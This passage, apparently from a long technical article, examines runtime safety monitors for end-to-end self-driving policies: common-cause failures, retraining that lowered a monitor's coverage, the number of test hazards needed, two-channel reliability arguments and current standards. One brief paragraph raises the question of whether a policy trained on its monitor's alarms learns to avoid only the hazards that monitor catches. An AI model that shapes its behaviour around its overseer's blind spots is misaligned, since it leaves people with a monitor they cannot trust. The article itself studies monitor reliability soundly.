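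*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) used a stricter test, replacing UniAD's learned planner with sixteen conventional ones that read the same detections, forecasts and road outlines. In 436 simulated scenarios, UniAD's own planner hit a car 182 times. The best conventional planner finished the route in 31 of those cases, so UniAD's perception must have been good enough for a planner to finish. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look could not determine whether perception or planning caused the collisions.

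The conventional planner did no better than UniAD's own planner against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD's forecasts didn't predict the turn. A monitor that relied on the same forecasts would miss the turn too. Readable outputs help the monitor most when they are correct but the planner fails to use them, as when UniAD drove into a stationary car that the conventional planner went around.

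If the policy overlooks someone, an independent checker can catch the error without the policy's object list, but only once the path becomes dangerous. The main losses from the policy's opacity are therefore early warning and clues about what went wrong.

### When the policy and the monitor fail together

A separate monitor appears to make the car much safer if it and the driving policy fail independently. If the policy fails once in 10,000 situations and the monitor misses 5% of those failures, both fail once in 200,000 situations.

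Now suppose that half of the policy's failures come from something that neither component can sense, such as a pedestrian hidden by glare that affects both sets of cameras. The monitor misses all of these and 5% of the others. More generally, the rate at which both fail is

*p*[*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*]

where *p* is the policy's failure rate, *c* is the share of its failures with a cause that also defeats the monitor, and *m* is the share of the other failures that the monitor misses. With *c* at 50%, this is 0.525 in 10,000, or about once in 19,000 situations. The monitor now only roughly halves the failure rate, whereas the calculation that assumed independence promised a twentyfold reduction.

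| Share of policy failures with a common cause | Both fail if the monitor misses 5% of the others | Both fail if it misses none of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Once in 200,000 | Never |
| 5% | Once in 103,000 | Once in 200,000 |
| 10% | Once in 69,000 | Once in 100,000 |
| 50% | Once in 19,000 | Once in 20,000 |

When half of the failures have a common cause, a monitor that catches all the others does little better than one that misses 5% of them. Reducing the share of common-cause failures from 50% to 10% cuts the joint failure rate by almost three quarters. A team would therefore gain far more from a different type of sensor than from a better algorithm on the same cameras.

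Separate sensors don't remove every common cause of failure, because two networks trained on the same recordings can both be out of model scope on the same ordinary street. Perfect sensing doesn't prevent every joint failure either. When Argus had perfect information from the simulator, more than 40% of the collisions on Bench2Drive still occurred.

Engineers can also easily overlook the share *c* in testing. If they measure the monitor on staged hazards in clear daylight, they may correctly find that it misses 5% of them. They would have to measure it on the policy's actual failures to discover that it misses more than half of those failures.

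### How a better driver can make its monitor less effective

The policy's failures change whenever engineers retrain it, so a monitor's coverage can change even if the monitor stays the same. Terrosi and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator with an end-to-end policy trained by reinforcement learning. Their monitor had a lidar, which the policy lacked, and used conventional software to compare the distance to an obstacle with the braking distance.

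They saved the driver at five points during its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. Each run lasted until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed every run that ended in a crash, letting the monitor brake only in the last two seconds so that an early false alarm couldn't change the drive and avoid the crash by accident. This setup also meant the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one.

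The table shows the first, second and fifth versions of the driver in two of the traffic settings. Coverage here is the share of crashes the monitor prevented.

| Traffic | Driver version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
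| Twice as many vehicles | First | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when it drove alone but 18% more often when the monitor was active. With the monitor, the fifth version was less safe than the second in all four traffic settings, although the difference in normal traffic was only 4%. It was still much safer than the first version.

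The monitor catches some kinds of hazard more reliably than others. Suppose an early version of a driving policy creates 100 hazards. Eighty are stationary obstacles straight ahead, of which the monitor catches 90%, and 20 are vehicles approaching from the side, of which it catches 20%. It prevents 76 crashes and misses the other 24 hazards.

Further training teaches the driver to avoid 60 of the stationary obstacles. The monitor now prevents 22 of the remaining 40 crashes, so its coverage falls from 76% to 55%, but the vehicle is safer, with 18 crashes instead of 24. Coverage may fall because the driver has learned to handle the easy cases by itself, so a lower figure is not necessarily a bad sign.

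The vehicle becomes less safe only if training also adds hazards that the monitor handles badly. If the driver becomes more aggressive at junctions and creates 35 side hazards instead of 20, the total still falls from 100 hazards to 55, which would look like a large improvement in a test of the driver alone. But the monitor catches only 25 of the 55, so crashes rise to 30.

An engineer who measured coverage once and kept using that figure would also underestimate the crash rate. With the monitor, the fifth version crashed 0.174 times per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic settings. If Terrosi and colleagues had assumed the same coverage as for the second version, they would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

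The driver in this experiment was very poor, and even the best version crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres when driving on its own in normal traffic. All five versions came from one training process, so the study can't show how often further training has this effect. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the problem can occur, not as an estimate for real cars. They also left out crashes that needless braking can cause, although the monitor raised false alarms on 0.4% to 1% of safe frames, or roughly two to six times a minute at ten frames a second.

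Even so, the result means that a company can't show a car is safe by multiplying an updated policy's failure rate by the miss rate its monitor had with the old policy. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess the policy and the monitor together after every change to the policy, which takes much more work than testing them separately.

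## How could anyone show that a monitor catches enough?

To assess the policy and the monitor together, testers expose the pair to hazards and count the misses. If they count no misses, the strength of the result depends on how many hazards the test contained.

### How many hazards a test needs

Suppose a monitor misses a share *m* of hazards, and a miss on one doesn't make a miss on another more likely. It then catches *n* hazards in a row with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 10%, engineers need a test that any worse monitor would have less than a 5% chance of passing. So 0.9ⁿ can be at most 0.05, which gives

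*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4

or 29 hazards without a miss. For a claim of at most 1%, the same calculation with 0.99 gives 298.1, or 299 hazards. A good approximation is 3/*m*. If the monitor misses one hazard during the test, the numbers rise to 46 and 473. A catch has to mean an alarm early enough for the fallback to help, since otherwise the test doesn't measure coverage.

Many published tests are too small to support strong claims. Cheng and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm before all 25 highway collisions. Even if none of those alarms happened by chance, this result rules out only miss rates above about 11%.

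Hazards are also slow to collect, because a good policy creates few of them. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) say in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* that matching the average human driver in Germany means having fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents an hour. Showing this through test driving alone would take about 300,000 hours without an accident.

Testing a policy and its monitor separately can save driving, but only if engineers stage the hazards for the monitor. If the policy creates a hazard at most once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 99% of them, the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁵ an hour. About 3,000 hours without a hazard would support the first claim with 95% confidence, and catching 299 hazards out of 299 would support the second with the same confidence. Confidence in both together may be only 90%. At one hazard per 1,000 hours,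 encountering 299 hazards on the road would take about 299,000 hours.

### Independent, representative and up to date

Staged hazards are often similar, so each adds less evidence than an independent one would. Ten versions of a cut-in that differ only in the colour of the other car provide little more evidence than one. A standard correction for grouped samples divides the sample size *n* by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the size of each group and *ρ* measures how similar the outcomes within a group are. With 300 hazards in groups of ten and a *ρ* of 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 55 independent hazards. Catching all 300 would then support a claim that the monitor misses at most about 5% of hazards, rather than 1%.

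The staged hazards also have to match those on the road. Suppose all 299 are in clear daylight, but 10% of real hazards involve low sun, and the monitor misses half of those. It then misses at least 5% of real hazards, even though the test seems to support a miss rate of at most 1%. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a test statistically valid only if each kind of case is as likely to appear in it as in real operation. The test also needs a sound way to decide whether each response was correct, which is difficult when a successful alarm prevents the crash that would have shown it was needed.

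Terrosi and colleagues found that retraining a policy can change the monitor's coverage, so even a valid test applies only to the policy that produced the hazards. A company that updates its policy every month would need a new set of hazards each time.

If engineers measure coverage separately for each type of hazard, they may be able to reuse some of the old evidence by recalculating the total for the new policy's mix of hazards. But each type needs its own sample, so ten types at the 1% level would take 2,990 hazards. Hazards within a type can also become harder to catch. For example, a policy that learns to brake earlier behind slow cars may leave only the most sudden stops for the monitor to catch.

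Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training a policy on its monitor's alarms would make the problem worse. That seems plausible, because the policy would learn to avoid the hazards the monitor catches. They leave the question to future research.

### Where the evidence can come from

| Source of evidence | What it can reveal about misses | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Plans that would have hit a real road user but raised no alarm | Whether the policy would have corrected itself, or how others would have reacted |
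| Closed-loop simulation | Whether the alarm and the fallback together prevent a crash | Misses caused by glare, dirt or behaviour that the simulator doesn't reproduce |
| Fault injection | Whether the monitor detects a chosen fault, and how quickly | How often the fault occurs, or faults that nobody thought of |
| Silent running in a fleet | Misses in real traffic that end in a crash, a near miss or a human takeover | Misses that leave no trace, and whether the fallback would have worked |

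Recorded drives contain real light and real people but few hazards, because human drivers avoid most of them. Engineers can produce thousands of hazards in a closed-loop simulation, where the policy controls the car and its actions affect what happens next, but making the simulation realistic is difficult. Terrosi and colleagues, for example, had to modify the simulated lidar because simulating the real one took too much computing power. Their monitor relied on that lidar, so its coverage might have been different with a real sensor.

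Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose, for example by freezing a camera image or corrupting a steering command. Engineers can easily run 299 tests this way, but if every test corrupts a steering command, the results support a claim only about that kind of fault. The method is most useful for finding common-cause failures. If engineers blind one camera and both the policy and the monitor miss the next pedestrian, they have found a shared weakness that testing either one alone might not have revealed.

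In silent running, the monitor runs in ordinary cars and records its alarms but can't intervene. Suppose 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, and the policy creates a hazard once in 10,000 hours. The fleet would then produce about one hazard a day, or 299 in about ten months. During that time the company can't change the policy without weakening the evidence. A human also has to be at the wheel to deal with the hazards, which is possible in a Level 2 car but not in an empty robotaxi.

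Silent running also measures false alarms in normal traffic, which staged tests can't do. Counting misses is harder, because engineers first have to know that a hazard existed. If drivers took over in 100 dangerous situations and the monitor had flagged 80 of them, its recall appears to be 80%. But this assumes that the monitor is equally good at detecting hazards that drivers overlooked. Both may miss a pedestrian hidden by glare, so the true recall is probably lower.

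### A model of hazards at junctions

Popov and colleagues estimate accident risk from the failure rates of a car's components, so that engineers can see which failures matter most before they have years of driving data. Their model describes a modular car and includes only hazards that require braking, such as a slower car ahead.

The model has eight driving states, one for each combination of whether the car is at a junction, whether it is travelling faster than 15 m/s and whether it is braking. Popov and colleagues used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how cars move between these states. When a hazard arises, the perception system may detect it at once or miss it for a short time. The driving policy may also respond wrongly to a detected hazard. An accident above 15 m/s counts as serious.

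Popov and colleagues calculated the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours, a little more than a year of non-stop driving. When perception missed one hazard in 1,000 and the policy was otherwise perfect, the chance of a serious accident was 0.1%. When perception was perfect but the policy failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵, it was 1.2%. These figures differ by a factor of 12, although Popov and colleagues describe the gap as two orders of magnitude.

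The policy's failure rate in this model counts only failures that the safety monitor doesn't correct. This rate also largely determined the result when both perception and the policy could fail. With the policy's rate fixed at 10⁻⁶, making perception failures ten times as likely barely changed the result.

The comparison is hard to interpret because it sets a failure rate over time against a probability per hazard. The model also treats an overlooked hazard as almost harmless. In fast driving between junctions, the car detects such a hazard after an average of 0.8 seconds. If the car met only one hazard a minute, it would overlook about 550 in 9,100 hours, yet the chance that any of them led to a serious accident would be 0.1%. That may be realistic for a slower car ahead, but not for a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

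An end-to-end policy has no separate perception stage, so overlooking a pedestrian counts as a failure of the policy. The model therefore can't show that perception matters less in such a car. It is more useful for showing how low the combined failure rate of the policy and monitor has to be. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, the total chance of an accident in 9,100 hours was more than 3%, which Popov and colleagues consider poor. At 10⁻⁶, it was well below 1%, but they say demonstrating so low a rate may be very challenging.

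### A second channel that may be free of faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to support strong claims with less testing. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. It was instead allowed to fail in at most one in 1,000 emergencies. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

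Multiplying the two systems' failure rates would make the pair look safer than it is, because some emergencies are harder than others. When one system fails, the emergency is more likely to be a hard one, so the other system is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking how likely it is that the simple system has any fault at all. They call a system perfect if it would never fail in a way that matters, however long it ran. Let *p* be the chance that the complex system fails in a given emergency, and *q* the chance that the simple one is imperfect. Both can fail only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect, so

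chance that both fail ≤ *p* × *q*

The multiplication is valid here because whether the simple system contains a fault doesn't depend on which emergency occurs. Engineers can estimate *p* by testing, and they can support the claim that *q* is small with formal proof, analysis and failure-free tests.

Nobody knows *p* and *q* exactly, and a mistake in the shared requirements could affect both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for common causes:

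chance that both fail ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p* × *q*

With the cautious values *C* = 10⁻⁵, *p* = 10⁻³ and *q* = 10⁻², the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing *p* and *q* to 10⁻⁴ each would shrink their product to 10⁻⁸, but common causes would keep the total at about 10⁻⁵.

For a system that runs continuously under a monitor, the corresponding limit is

rate of undetected failures ≤ *M* + *F* × *q*

where *F* is the failure rate of the main system, *q* is now the chance that the monitor is imperfect, and *M* covers failures caused by shared parts such as sensors. Suppose a driving policy fails once in 1,000 hours, *q* is 10⁻², and shared cameras cause an undetected failure once in 10,000 hours. The total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, and the shared cameras account for more than 90% of it.

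### Whether a learned monitor qualifies

A learned monitor doesn't qualify as "possibly perfect" in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. They hold that a single failure in testing ends that claim, and engineers must then replace the whole channel. Each learned monitor in the collision tests described earlier either missed some hazards or can't be assumed to catch every one. A neural network also has no simple specification against which engineers could prove it correct.

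Shared inputs weaken the case further. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a monitor that receives the same inputs as the component it watches and predicts how risky that component's output is. Such a monitor may be useful, but a blinded camera would affect both the monitor and the component, which increases *M*.

*Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail, but so rarely that the difference from a perfect one hardly matters. A monitor that misses one hazard in 100 falls far short of even this weaker standard.

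A simple checker is easier to verify. The 32-line monitor in *Certified Control* comes with a proof, and openpilot's firmware compares commands with fixed limits. But a proof can show only that the code applies its rule correctly, and the rule may be poor at identifying danger.

Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went through a series of stalls in 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as faulty data because they were considered implausible. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor followed its rule and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays for a while during the recovery.

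Littlewood and Rushby judge how well a rule matches the real danger by its reliability rather than its perfection, because the match varies from case to case. Even if the code of a car's checker were flawless, engineers would still need 29 or 299 representative hazards to test how well its rule predicts danger.

False alarms need a separate claim. Littlewood and Rushby note that the monitor alone is responsible for false alarms, so either it must almost certainly be free of faults that cause them, or their consequences must be mild. The consequences are not mild when a false alarm triggers an emergency stop in traffic.

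### What standards and regulations require

| Text | Status in October 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Full international standard since 2022 | Developers identify and reduce hazards that arise without a fault, and set their own validation targets |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Provisional specification from 2024 | Developers argue that a vehicle's AI components are safe, and plan safety measures for when they are in use |
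| UL 4600 | Third edition, from March 2023 | Developers justify the safety of a product that operates without human supervision |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted in June 2026, with the objection period still running | Manufacturers show that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk, including when it needs a fallback |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted in June 2026, for countries to put into their own law | Much the same as Regulation 185 |

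None of these texts sets a minimum share of hazards that a monitor must catch. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, does give targets of up to 99% for the share of certain random hardware faults that a design must control. But those targets don't apply when a network overlooks a pedestrian while its hardware is working.

ISO 21448 covers that kind of failure. But *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 as insufficient for Levels 3 to 5, and recommends UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap.

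Under UL 4600, a company has to make a safety case for a particular use in a particular environment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the standard is not a test and prescribes no technology. A company could therefore use an independent checker, a learned probe or neither, as long as it can justify the choice.

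The two UN texts take a similar approach. They rely more on safety management, the safety case and reports from cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to Japan's representative, who co-chairs the group that drafted them (GlobalAutoRegs' meeting record, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers' test environments, including virtual ones, must also meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

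The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the new rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). But under a United Nations notice (2026), countries have six months to object to Regulation 185. The UN received the draft on 28 July, so that period can't end before late January 2027. The global technical regulation requires each country to act. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expect Canada to update its vehicle safety standards in the coming years.

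The UN rules are more specific about fallbacks than about monitors. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the rules distinguish between features that need a person who can take over and features that don't. If the person doesn't respond, the car must by itself reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's counterpart to a minimal risk condition. A proposed amendment from June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to describe how a feature responds to failures, including any fallback, redundancy or diversity of systems, and to document the limits of each simulation tool.

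Manufacturers must report cases in which a car needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the draft did not require a report under this heading if the car stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. For example, a robotaxi that stopped in front of a fire station would have counted as having reached the condition.

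A fixed minimum for coverage would also have drawbacks, because it ignores how often the driving policy creates hazards. If a car's policy creates a hazard every ten hours and its monitor catches 99% of them, one gets through every 1,000 hours on average. A second car, whose policy creates a hazard only every 1,000 hours, would let one through every 10,000 hours with a monitor that catches 90%. A minimum of 95% would accept the first car and reject the second, although the second lets through a tenth as many hazards.

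Without a required number, however, the outcome depends on the assessor. One company could base its safety case on 29 caught hazards and another on 299, and none of these texts provides a way to determine whether either is enough. An assessor can still ask how many of the hazards were independent, which version of the policy produced them, and how many alarms came too late.
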